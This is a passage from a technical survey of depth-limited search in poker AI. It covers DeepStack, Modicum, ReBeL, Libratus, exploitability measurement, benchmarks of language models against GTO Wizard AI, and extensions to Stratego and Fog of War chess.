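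The buckets in the network's input reintroduce some of the problems of card abstraction. Hopner and Loza Mencía trained similar networks on 300,000 solved situations, far fewer than DeepStack used. Replacing the buckets with the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands cut the prediction error on new situations by about half, from 0.0297 to 0.0143 on the measure that DeepStack used for training.

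### From 10^160 decision points to 10^7

Stopping after four actions reduces the first search from more than 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. That upper limit is still about 300 times the number of decision points in the whole of limit hold'em, so DeepStack also restricts the actions in its search tree to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. That leaves about 10^7 decision points, which it can solve in under five seconds on a single gaming graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080.

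To choose the bet sizes, Moravčík and colleagues solved 100 random river situations with different menus. They measured the error against a longer run with nine bet sizes:

| Bets allowed, besides fold and call | Size of the tree | Error in the values (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Half pot, all-in | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| Pot, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
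| Nine sizes | 555,000 | 18.1 |

Allowing only a pot-sized bet and all-in was almost as accurate as allowing many more bet sizes. DeepStack mostly uses these two sizes for later actions in its search tree and includes more for its own next move.

This restriction affects only the bets that DeepStack plans for. It always starts from the actual pot, so it avoids the mistakes Claudico made when it played on with a strategy for the wrong pot size.

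### Why the network can merge betting histories

CFR cannot merge two betting histories just because they lead to the same pot, but DeepStack's network does not take the betting history as input. The ranges it takes instead contain everything about the earlier betting that still matters.

In the example where Anna has aces or jacks, Ben should fold his queens on the river if she raised first, but call if she called first. The value network receives different ranges for the two histories, so it can give his queens different values.

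Now suppose Anna had raised first with half of her aces and half of her jacks. Her range would then contain equal numbers of aces and jacks after either history. If Ben's ranges also matched, the rest of the hand would be the same game, with the same public cards, chips left to bet and probabilities for every pair of private hands. An equilibrium for one would be an equilibrium for the other, so the same values would be correct for both. CFR calls the network with new ranges in every iteration, so nobody has to decide in advance which histories to merge.

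At the start of a betting round, the pot, cards and ranges fully describe the state of the game. In the middle of a round, the players' options also depend on the bet they face. DeepStack avoids this complication by using its networks only between rounds.

About 10^95 pre-flop betting sequences lead to a flop with decisions still to make, but merging those with the same pot size leaves only 19,801 cases. With 1,755 flops after merging suits, there are about 35 million combinations of pot and cards. The ranges are still a challenge, because each player's can vary continuously in more than a thousand dimensions. The network has to estimate values for ranges it has never seen, and it may get them wrong.

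### DeepStack's error bound

Moravčík and colleagues proved that a program of this kind can get as close to an equilibrium as we like, given accurate enough values and enough computation. If the error of the value function is less than ε, and each search runs *T* iterations of CFR, the exploitability is less than

$$k_1\,\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the value function. ε is the sum of the errors for all the hands at a public state, so a small average error can still make ε large. More iterations don't reduce this term. The second term comes from stopping CFR after *T* iterations, and it shrinks as *T* grows.

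The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game and on where the searches stop. In the proof, *k*₁ is at least the number of subgames that begin at the depth limit, while *k*₂ grows with the size of the search tree and the range of payoffs. Both also grow with the number of searches in a hand, because each search inherits the errors of the one before. After *d* re-solving steps, the full bound is

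$$(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon+(d+1)\,\frac{k}{\sqrt T},$$

where *j* and *k* are the constants for a single search. With four re-solving steps, the value error counts nine times and the CFR error five times.

The bound doesn't apply to DeepStack as it actually played, because the theorem requires every legal action to be in the search tree. Suppose Ben's best bet is 1.7 times the pot, but the only bets in the tree are pot-sized and all-in. The search then underestimates what Ben can earn, and DeepStack may choose an action that leaves it open to that bet. DeepStack can find a good response once Ben makes the bet, but it cannot take back its earlier action, and the theorem doesn't limit how much it can lose as a result.

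DeepStack departs from the theory in other ways. When it acts first in a round, its search assumes 90% of the time that the opponent's hand comes from an estimated range, so the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong. It also sets the limits on the opponent's hands using values from its own solution, although the theorem requires the values of a best response. In early tests on smaller games, this second shortcut generally made the strategies less exploitable, but there is no proof that it works.

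### Modicum: letting the opponent choose how to continue

In Modicum, the HUNL program by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the hand when the search reaches the depth limit. Each state at the limit has a separate value for each of these strategies, and the value function needs no ranges.

In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes, the search failed because rock, paper and scissors all had the value 0. If player 2 can choose a reply at the depth limit, each of player 1's moves has three values, one for each reply. Rock is worth 0 against rock, −1 against paper and 2 against scissors. Player 2 has to choose without seeing player 1's move, so the search now contains the whole game and CFR finds the equilibrium.

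A poker player has far too many possible strategies to list, so Modicum uses only a few. On the flop it uses the opponent's blueprint strategy and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. To get the version that folds more, the program multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales. If the blueprint folds 5% of the time, calls 60% and raises 35%, the new version folds about 34%, calls 41% and raises 24%. Before the flop, Modicum uses ten strategies, which it finds by repeatedly solving the first round, computing a good response to the solution and adding that response to the list.

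The opponent chooses a strategy separately at each information set, so even ten strategies give 10^100 combinations across 100 information sets.

Brown and colleagues proved that this method finds an equilibrium strategy if the values come from a true equilibrium and the list includes every possible strategy for the opponent. Modicum meets neither condition. It also uses unsafe solving before the flop, on the flop and the first time it solves on the turn.

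The method needs much less computation than DeepStack's, as the researchers' comparison shows. The first two rows are for a version of Modicum that uses a neural network, while the main version estimates flop values by playing out sample hands.

| | DeepStack | Modicum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe a situation | Over 2,000 | 34 |
| Values returned | Over 1,000 | 4 |
| Evaluations per situation in one search | One per iteration | One |
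| Preparation | Over 1,000,000 core hours | Under 1,000 core hours |

Modicum ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its values take less computation than DeepStack's because they only involve responses to one fixed strategy, the blueprint, while DeepStack's network has to predict equilibrium values for any pair of ranges. But if the blueprint is poor, Modicum's values are too, and each extra strategy on the list makes the search slower.

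In later versions of the method, both players choose a strategy at the depth limit, so each state there has a small table of values. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) calls these "matrix-valued states".

### ReBeL: learning the values through self-play

ReBeL, by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, again uses values for public belief states, which depend on both players' ranges, but it learns them through self-play.

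Brown and colleagues explain public belief states with a simple card game. Each player receives one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players can then work out how likely each of them is to hold each card. If the players already know each other's strategies, the two versions are strategically identical, but the second has no hidden information. Its position is a public belief state with 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a move consists of 156 probabilities.

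This second game has far too many possible moves for a program to search it like chess in practice, since each move is a long list of probabilities. ReBeL therefore uses CFR to search the original game and a network to provide the values at the depth limit.

During training, ReBeL starts at the beginning of a hand and solves a depth-limited subgame. It saves the resulting values for the starting ranges as a training example for its value network. It then picks one of the situations at the depth limit, solves a new subgame from there, and repeats this until the hand ends. At first the network's values are meaningless, but the last subgames of a hand end in real payoffs, so their values become accurate first. Earlier subgames can then use those values. One player sometimes acts at random so that the training data also covers unusual situations.

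DeepStack's training examples had random ranges, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. They tested random ranges against self-play in a version of HUNL where both players check or call until the turn. With self-play training, ReBeL became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack avoided this problem by using its hand buckets and by basing pot sizes on how earlier programs had played. ReBeL needed less poker knowledge but used up to 128 machines, each with eight GPUs, to generate training data.

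ReBeL makes its search safe without a gadget game. It picks one of CFR's iterations at random and assumes that both players follow their strategies from that iteration. In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes, suppose CFR estimates player 1's strategy as 0.4001 rock, 0.3999 paper and 0.2 scissors. The best reply to that strategy is always paper, and an opponent who knew this would always play scissors. Player 1's strategy can be quite different in a single iteration, so the reply depends on which iteration ReBeL picks. Brown and colleagues proved that over all the possible picks, ReBeL's play is close to an equilibrium if the value network is accurate. This holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, as long as they don't know which iteration it picked.

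Like DeepStack, ReBeL considers only a few bet sizes in HUNL, and at most nine actions per decision. If the opponent bets a different amount, the program adds that bet to the search tree.

### Faster and better searches since 2025

*Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2025) speeds up this method by removing bad actions before CFR starts. A group of neural networks estimates a lower and an upper limit for the value of each action. Suppose calling is worth between −0.4 and 0.8 big blinds, and going all-in between −9 and −3. The lowest estimate for calling is above the highest estimate for going all-in, so the program removes the all-in and everything that follows it. The program also merges hands with similar present and future values. In HUNL, it got close to an equilibrium in 1% to 2% of the solving time that a copy of DeepStack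 needed. The pruning is permanent, so if the estimated limits are wrong, the search cannot recover a good action that it has removed.

Li and Huang also report that TurboReBeL, a version of ReBeL's method, speeds up training 250-fold. Their parallel solver uses TurboReBeL to train the network for the depth limit.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) improve the gadget game in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. In Coin Toss, every *q* from ½ to ¾ solved the gadget game, although some of these strategies were twice as exploitable as others. Even the rough solution, with its pointless forfeits, solved it. CFR does not distinguish between these solutions, because the opponent can take the fixed payoff and avoid the subgame. The researchers make the opponent play on with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, so the program has to play well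 against every hand. The old strategy can determine how often the opponent plays on with each one.

In tests on Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, this change reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases and usually didn't make it worse. With the old strategy as a guide, the method did about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee. The change doesn't help in Coin Toss, where the rough solution has player 1 playing on with heads 60% of the time. The method would therefore choose *q* = ¾, which is as exploitable as the rough solution. It would choose *q* = ½ if it expected more tails. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet tried the method on Texas hold'em.

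They also found that the original gadget game can do better than the version that maximises the minimum margin, which many researchers had assumed was always superior. In Coin Toss, for example, the original allows *q* = ½, while the other version requires ⅝. DeepStack's developers had noticed in early tests that the original worked better for them.

In May 2026, Li and Huang published a solver that runs these searches in parallel. Their largest test used three raise sizes and stacks of 64 times the pot, which gave a tree with 853 nodes. Each of the two players can hold 1,176 different hands on the flop, so the tree has 853 × 2 × 1,176 = 2,006,256 information sets. There are 1,271,256 ways to deal both players' hands, so the tree has 853 × 1,271,256 = 1,084,381,368 game states.

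One iteration took 54 milliseconds on the flop, 52 on the turn and 47 on the river. The test ran on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine, with five processor threads and one GPU. On the flop and turn, the GPU estimates the values at the depth limit while the processor works out how likely each player is to reach each situation. A single thread took more than three times as long per iteration. All these times include the speedup from pruning.

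At this speed, the solver can complete about 100 iterations in five seconds. DeepStack ran 1,000 iterations in about six seconds on the flop, but after its first action it considered only pot-sized bets and all-ins. Li and Huang's solver reached about one-seventh the exploitability of PokerRL, an open-source solver, in the same time on a small river subgame with pruning turned off.

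## How strong is depth-limited play, and how far is it from a solution?

Programs that search during play have beaten professional players and the best programs that relied on abstraction alone. Nobody knows how close they are to an equilibrium, because measuring exploitability requires traversing the whole game tree, as CFR does.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues asked each of them to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the best three. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands.

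DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g over all 44,852 hands, nearly ten times what professionals consider a good margin. After an adjustment for luck, the estimate was 486 ± 40 (both ranges are 95% confidence intervals). Against the 11 players who finished, DeepStack won an adjusted 394 mbb/g, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant. The best of the 11, Martin Sturc, lost an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/g, so he may have been DeepStack's equal.

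Brown and Sandholm object that these professionals did not specialise in HUNL, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat earlier programs. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) strengthened the second objection by reporting that a reimplementation of DeepStack lost by 63 ± 40 mbb/g to Slumbot, a program that plays from a precomputed abstract strategy. The reimplementation may have been weaker than the original. Its developers then improved the solver, the network and the choice of bet sizes, and the resulting program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb/g.

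### Removing luck from the results

Sturc finished his match ahead by 515 mbb/g, but with a margin of error of 575. Luck affects HUNL results so much that raw winnings are weak evidence of skill even after thousands of hands. Narrowing DeepStack's overall interval from ±220 to ±50 would have required (220/50)² ≈ 19 times as many hands, or about 870,000.

Most recent matches use a correction for luck called AIVAT, which relies on a program's estimates of what each hand is worth. Suppose one river card in four would help Anna. The program values her position at 1,500 chips if such a card comes and −300 if it doesn't, an average of 150. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 1,350 chips from her result, and otherwise it adds 450. Over many hands these corrections cancel out, because ¼ × 1,350 = ¾ × 450. This holds even if the estimates are wrong, so AIVAT does not favour either player, but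 poor estimates make it remove less of the luck. Baselines in Monte Carlo CFR work on the same principle.

AIVAT can also correct for a player's random choices if the researchers know the probabilities behind them. It can therefore correct for DeepStack happening to bluff at a bad moment, but not for a human doing the same. In DeepStack's match, it reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which made the result about as precise as playing 44 times as many hands would have.

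### Libratus against four specialists

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands in 20 days against four HUNL specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. They shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how well each player did. Libratus won 147 mbb/g, or about 1.76 million chips. Brown, Sandholm and Amos give a 95% margin of error of 77 mbb/g.

The organisers did not use AIVAT. As in the Claudico match, they dealt the same cards to pairs of players with the sides reversed. When both players were all-in before the river, the organisers also split the pot according to the average result over all the cards that could still come.

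The professionals had good conditions for finding weaknesses in Libratus. Every evening they received records of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded. They could analyse these records with any software, bring in outside helpers and agree on which bet sizes each would test the next day. They could also take as long as they liked over a decision.

However, Libratus changed during the match. Each night it picked three preflop bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from the sizes in its blueprint. It computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning. It also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so that the professionals had to keep adapting. The result is therefore strong evidence that four experts could not find a lasting weakness in 20 days, but it doesn't measure how exploitable Libratus was on any given day.

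Libratus finished ahead of all four, though its lead over Kim was only 29 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of about 78. Kim later lost to ReBeL by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. These margins are too uncertain to establish which program was better against him.

### Matches between programs

The table below gives 95% intervals for DeepStack, Libratus, Modicum and ReBeL. For ReBeL, this means roughly doubling the standard deviations that Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues report. The margins of error for Supremus and GTO Wizard AI are as published.

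| Winner | Opponent | Hands | Margin (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus | Four specialists | 120,000 | 147 ± 77 |
| Libratus | Baby Tartanian8 | – | 63 ± 28 |
| Modicum | Baby Tartanian8 | – | 6 ± 5 |
| Modicum | Slumbot | – | 11 ± 9 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 135 |
| ReBeL | Baby Tartanian8 | – | 9 ± 8 |
| ReBeL | Slumbot | – | 45 ± 10 |
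| Supremus | Slumbot | 150,000 | 176 ± 44 |
| GTO Wizard AI | Slumbot | 150,000 | 194 ± 41 |

Baby Tartanian8 won the annual computer competition in 2016 and Slumbot won it in 2018, the last time it took place. Both play from stored tables. GTO Wizard AI is a commercial program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks and computes its strategy during play. Its makers report that it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022.

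Search accounts for much of this strength. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/g, whereas the full program won by 63. Modicum's blueprint lost to Slumbot by 11 ± 8, but with depth-limited search Modicum won by the same amount. Modicum needed 700 core hours of preparation, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8.

The margins cannot be added together to place the programs on a single scale of strength. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 mbb/g and Slumbot by 11 mbb/g, while Baby Tartanian8 beat Slumbot by 36 ± 12 mbb/g. If the margins were additive, Modicum would have beaten Slumbot by about 42 mbb/g.

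### Why winning does not show closeness to an equilibrium

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an action that loses chips even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand. The second is choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies, which loses no chips until the opponent adapts.

When Anna bets 600 chips into a pot of 600 on the river and bluffs as often as in equilibrium, Ben loses nothing by folding every time, so a match between them would never reveal that he folds too often. But an opponent who noticed could bluff with every weak hand and win the 600-chip pot each time.

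GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so it did not take full advantage even of a player who always folds. It won 646 ± 17 mbb/g out of a possible 750, presumably because it kept folding some of its own weak hands in the small blind when any raise would have won the pot.

The gap can be much larger for a more complicated strategy. Local best response, the simple opponent that has access to a program's probabilities, won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot. GTO Wizard AI won 194 mbb/g from Slumbot, less than a twentieth as much.

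A change can improve a program's results while making it easier to exploit. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from the later rounds of Libratus's blueprint, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from −8 ± 15 to +18 ± 21 mbb/g. The intervals overlap, but Brown and Sandholm report that this kind of editing generally helps against opponents who don't adapt. It also makes the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. The finished version of Libratus did not use it in the last two rounds.

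In limit hold'em, researchers can compute exploitability exactly and compare it with match results. Moravčík and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Johanson and others that found no discernible relationship between the two.

### Why nobody can compute the exploitability

Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that finding the best response to a fixed strategy is roughly 1,000 times easier than finding an equilibrium in large games. That difference hardly matters in HUNL, because a best response still has to cover on the order of 10^161 information sets.

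Programs that search add another obstacle because they don't store a complete strategy. Researchers have to run DeepStack's search, which takes a few seconds, to find out what it would do in a given situation. One search covers every hand DeepStack could hold at a public state, but there are about 10^95 betting sequences before the flop alone.

Matches cannot establish how close a program is to a solution, even when AIVAT reduces the variance of the results. Bowling and colleagues called limit hold'em essentially solved at an exploitability of about 1 mbb/g. Narrowing the confidence interval in DeepStack's match from ±40 to ±1 mbb/g would take 1,600 times as many hands, or about 72 million. Even then, the match would only measure DeepStack's performance against one group of opponents, and others might beat it by more.

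### What local best response found

Moravčík and colleagues tested local best response against DeepStack with four sets of options for local best response. Local best response lost every time, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. In one test it could choose from 56 bet sizes on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its neural network, and it lost by 602 ± 214 mbb/g. Giving DeepStack fewer or more bet sizes made no clear difference.

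These results rule out the kind of weakness that lost the older programs thousands of mbb/g, at least where local best response could find it. They do not put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, and how much local best response wins depends heavily on which bets it may use. Against the player who always folds, it wins the full 750 mbb/g if it can bet, but only 250 mbb/g if it can only call or fold.

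A program's result against local best response can also depend on which bets local best response is allowed to use. The strategy that kept all hands separate won when both used the same bets, but lost heavily when local best response could use others. ReBeL's win by 881 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of 94, comes from a test with the first, narrower set of bets. ReBeL adds unexpected bets to its search tree, so it probably doesn't have the same weakness, but this test would not have detected it if it did.

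### Exact measurements in smaller games

Researchers can compute exact exploitability if they shorten the game and limit the bets. Brown and Sandholm tested the methods behind Libratus in this way. In the first three games below, both players had two bet sizes, and the program solved the last betting round again when it got there. In the fourth, the opponent could also use a third bet size that was missing from the program's abstraction, and the program either translated it or solved a new subgame. The exploitabilities are in mbb/g:

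| Test | Without search | With safe search |
|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds, smaller game | 91.3 | 22.6 |
| Two betting rounds, larger game | 41.3 | 9.84 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 72.6 |
| Unexpected bet size | 1,465 | 119 |

Search made the strategies 4 to 12 times less exploitable, but none came near the standard of 1 mbb/g. In the last test, the best opponent could still win more than twice what a professional considers a good margin. Each test isolates one part of Libratus, so these numbers don't measure how exploitable the whole program is.

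Brown, Sandholm and Amos measured depth-limited search in a no-limit game that ends after the flop betting. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, but the program's abstraction included only bets of half the pot and the full pot. When the search used one value for each position at the depth limit, the program was more exploitable than if it had simply translated the bet. With 16 values, it was almost as hard to exploit as if its abstraction had included the bet from the start. The subgame was about 10,000 times smaller than one that continued to the end of the hand.

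The ReBeL test closest to HUNL used a version of the game where betting starts on the turn. ReBeL's result was equivalent to about 125 iterations of CFR, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues note that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000. But they measured ReBeL's result for a single set of four public cards, and the game leaves out all betting before the turn, where a full program has to look furthest ahead.

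The researchers also measured ReBeL's exploitability in several small versions of Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. It was roughly ten times that of CFR run on the full game with the same number of iterations. ReBeL's figures are upper limits, because the researchers estimated its strategy by averaging over a limited number of runs.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

A newer approach is to train a program to beat one particular opponent. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing poker programs, includes such a method for no-limit hold'em. The program under test keeps its strategy fixed, so only the learner adapts and the task is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Unlike local best response, the learner can find plans that accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

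The learner's average winnings are again only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better learner might win more. Practice against a program that searches is also slow. DeepStack averaged 7.2 seconds per hand, so ten million practice hands would take more than two years on one machine.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) compares trained opponents with exact best responses in small games, then uses trained opponents in large games without hidden information. It also suggests measuring a player's strength by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

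Researchers developing new methods still mostly measure exploitability in toy games. *BluffJAX* (October 2026) reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but compares two-player Texas hold'em programs by their results against a trained copy of ReBeL.

### Is GTO Wizard AI close to unexploitable?

*GTO Wizard Benchmark*, written by the developers of GTO Wizard AI, says that the system's strategy has "close to zero exploitability" but gives no measurement. Its evidence is the win over Slumbot and a series of wins over language models, which mainly show how many mistakes those opponents make.

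None of these opponents searched for weaknesses in GTO Wizard AI. Slumbot plays a fixed strategy. The language models received a description of only the current hand, so they had no record of how GTO Wizard AI had played earlier hands.

The claim could be right. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play for arbitrary stacks and bet sizes, so it should avoid the translation errors that made older programs so exploitable. Similar methods also do fairly well in small games where exploitability can be measured exactly. But Slumbot also did well in competition, even though local best response could win thousands of mbb/g from it. The published results would be compatible with an exploitability of either 5 or 500 mbb/g for GTO Wizard AI.

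The benchmark's developers plan to add adaptive opponents so that it can also test for errors in how often a program takes each action. To test GTO Wizard AI itself convincingly, outsiders would need to train programs against a fixed version of it or run local best response with access to its action probabilities.

### Language models without CFR

General-purpose language models can now play HUNL without any game-solving algorithm, though they still lose to GTO Wizard AI. In March 2026, its developers published results for 14 models that each played 5,000 hands. The models received the cards and betting as text and had no calculators or other tools.

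The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 16 ± 3 bb/100, or 160 mbb/g. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136 bb/100, about twice as much as a player who always folds. The newer GPT-5.4 finished 29 bb/100 ahead in chips, but after AIVAT's correction for luck, its estimated result was a loss of 17.8 ± 3.7 bb/100.

Some of the mistakes were misreadings. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 confused cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. GPT-4 once took three fives on the table for five of a kind. The models also choose the action that looks best for the hand they hold, without considering what else they could hold in the same situation. GPT-5.3, for example, reraised from the big blind only with its best hands. An opponent who noticed could fold nearly everything to those reraises, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, so results against it understate how exploitable the models are.

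In May, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut these losses by about half or more with a library of written poker advice. Ordinary code first classifies the situation, using 23 types of hand and about 60 betting patterns. It then selects the relevant advice and works out which actions are reasonable, based partly on how many more bets are worth making or calling with a hand of that strength. The language model chooses among those actions. No solver runs during play, although the experts who wrote the library had learned from solvers.

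These are results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/g, with standard errors as Li and colleagues report them:

| Player | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −57 ± 21 | −132 ± 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −80 ± 29 | −204 ± 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −87 ± 64 | −170 ± 28 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | −132 ± 19 | – |
| Slumbot | – | −194 ± 41 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 without them, and GPT-5.5 with the rules did clearly better than either. In the rules-only version, the code took the first action on its list of reasonable ones.

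With the library, all three language models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. None of the models played Slumbot, whose result comes from a match four years earlier, and Modicum's results show that two matches don't reliably predict a third. A smaller loss also doesn't mean lower exploitability. The fixed rules lost less than Slumbot too, even though an opponent who knew them could predict every action.

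According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public site, no major language model has beaten GTO Wizard AI. The models improved considerably between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, so those released since May 2026 may well come closer.

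## Does the approach carry over to games with more hidden information?

The search methods of DeepStack and ReBeL carry over to other games only if the players' hidden information has few possible values. These methods need a probability for each possibility, such as each hand a player could hold in poker, and some games have too many possibilities to list. Recent programs have beaten the best human players at two such games, Fog of War chess and Stratego. They search during play, but without the poker methods' theoretical guarantees.

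### A short list of hands

HUNL has an enormous game tree but very little hidden information. Each player holds one of 1,326 hands, and both players see every action. A range is therefore a list of at most 1,326 probabilities, which shrinks to 1,081 by the river as public cards rule out hands. A value network can easily take two of these lists as input.

The two lists can stay separate because each player's betting depends only on their own cards. The two private hands have 1.6 million possible combinations, but a program needs only one range per player and a correction for the fact that no card can be in both hands. With six players there are about 1.5 × 10^18 combinations. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus could still search during six-player games in 2019 because it used shortcuts of this kind. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for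 imperfect-information games* that the search would not have been feasible without them.

A game can also have a lot of hidden information and almost no betting. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 13 cards from an ordinary deck. Anna can bet or check, and if she bets, Ben can call or fold. The betting has only two decision points, so there is nothing for a depth limit to cut. But each player could hold any of 635,013,559,600 hands, so a single range would take 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per probability.

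### Stratego and Fog of War chess

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Both players see every move, but a piece's type stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the game tree at about 10^535 nodes. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements of one player's pieces at more than 10^33. A range, which gives a probability for each arrangement, would therefore take up more than 10^33 bytes at one byte per probability, over a billion billion times as much as CFR's tables for limit hold'em.

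Fog of War chess hides the moves as well. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. The number of positions a player has to consider can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves.

The poker methods would also have to include positions that the player has already ruled out. Suppose the true position is P, but Anna cannot tell it from Q. In Q, Ben could not rule out R, and in R, Anna could not rule out S. Anna knows that the position is not S, but her play in S could still matter because she would have to play the same way in R, which affects what Ben should do in Q. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine such steps connect two very different positions, each reached after two moves by both players. All positions connected this way form a *common-knowledge set*.

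| Game | Possibilities one player cannot tell apart | Size of the common-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | 1 | 1 |
| HUNL | up to 1,225 | up to 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | often 10^6, sometimes 10^9 | can reach 10^18 |
| Stratego, after the setup | over 10^33 | over 10^66 |

The last figure is the square of 10^33, since both players' arrangements are hidden.

### Student of Games: one method for four games

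Student of Games, by Schmid and colleagues, plays chess, Go, HUNL and the board game Scotland Yard with the same algorithm. It starts with a small tree below the current public state and alternates between two steps. First it runs CFR on the tree, using a neural network to estimate the values at the edge. Then it simulates a line of play and adds new states where the line leaves the tree. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly or that CFR currently plays, so the tree grows mostly along lines that good players would choose.

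In chess and Go, each range is a single number because the players have no hidden information. In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a player called Mr X around a map of London. They see which kind of transport he takes, but they see his location only on certain rounds. Because some moves are hidden, the program's last search may not have included the current public state. If not, the program starts re-solving from an earlier state that the search did include.

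The program trains its network through self-play. These are some of its results:

| Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8, four threads, one second per move | Higher rating in a tournament |
| Go | AlphaZero | Won 2 of 400 games |
| HUNL | Slumbot | Won by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, the best earlier program | Won 55% of games |

In Scotland Yard, PimBot ran 10 million simulations per search, while Student of Games ran only 400. In HUNL, Student of Games considered only one bet size per hand, picked at random between half the pot and the full pot. Local best response, limited to folding and calling, lost to it by 434 ± 9 mbb/g.

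Student of Games keeps a guarantee like DeepStack's. After one initial search and *D* re-solving steps, its exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\left(F\epsilon+N\,U\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

*F* is the largest number of public states at the edge of the search tree, ε the error of the value function, *U* the largest possible difference in value between two strategies, *A* the largest number of actions and *T* the number of CFR iterations. *N* is an upper bound on the number of information sets inside the tree, which grows with the amount of hidden information. A public state adds at most 1,326 to *N* in HUNL, but could add 10^33 in Stratego. *T* would have to be about 10^60 times as large to compensate. The bound is probably far too pessimistic, as CFR's bounds usually are, but the program would still have to list all 10^33 possibilities. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge this limit and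 suggest that a future program could work with a sample of the possibilities.

As with DeepStack, the guarantee doesn't cover play in HUNL, because the search leaves out most bet sizes.

### Obscuro: ignoring remote possibilities

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, never computes the common-knowledge set. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually at most a million, and picks no more than a few hundred at random for each search. It combines these with the search tree from its previous move.

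The program then removes positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows. In the example above, it would keep P and Q, which Anna considers possible, and R, which, as far as she knows, Ben might consider possible. It would drop positions far enough along the chain. Kubíček and colleagues call this *knowledge-limited* subgame solving, in contrast to the common-knowledge methods used in poker.

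Obscuro solves the remaining game with predictive CFR+ while other processor threads extend the tree. The chess engine Stockfish 14 evaluates each position at the edge of the tree as if both players could see the whole board. Obscuro then picks a move at random from at most three of the most likely moves in its strategy.

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The previous best program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
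| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |

The top player had a night to analyse Obscuro's play between the first ten games and the last ten. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

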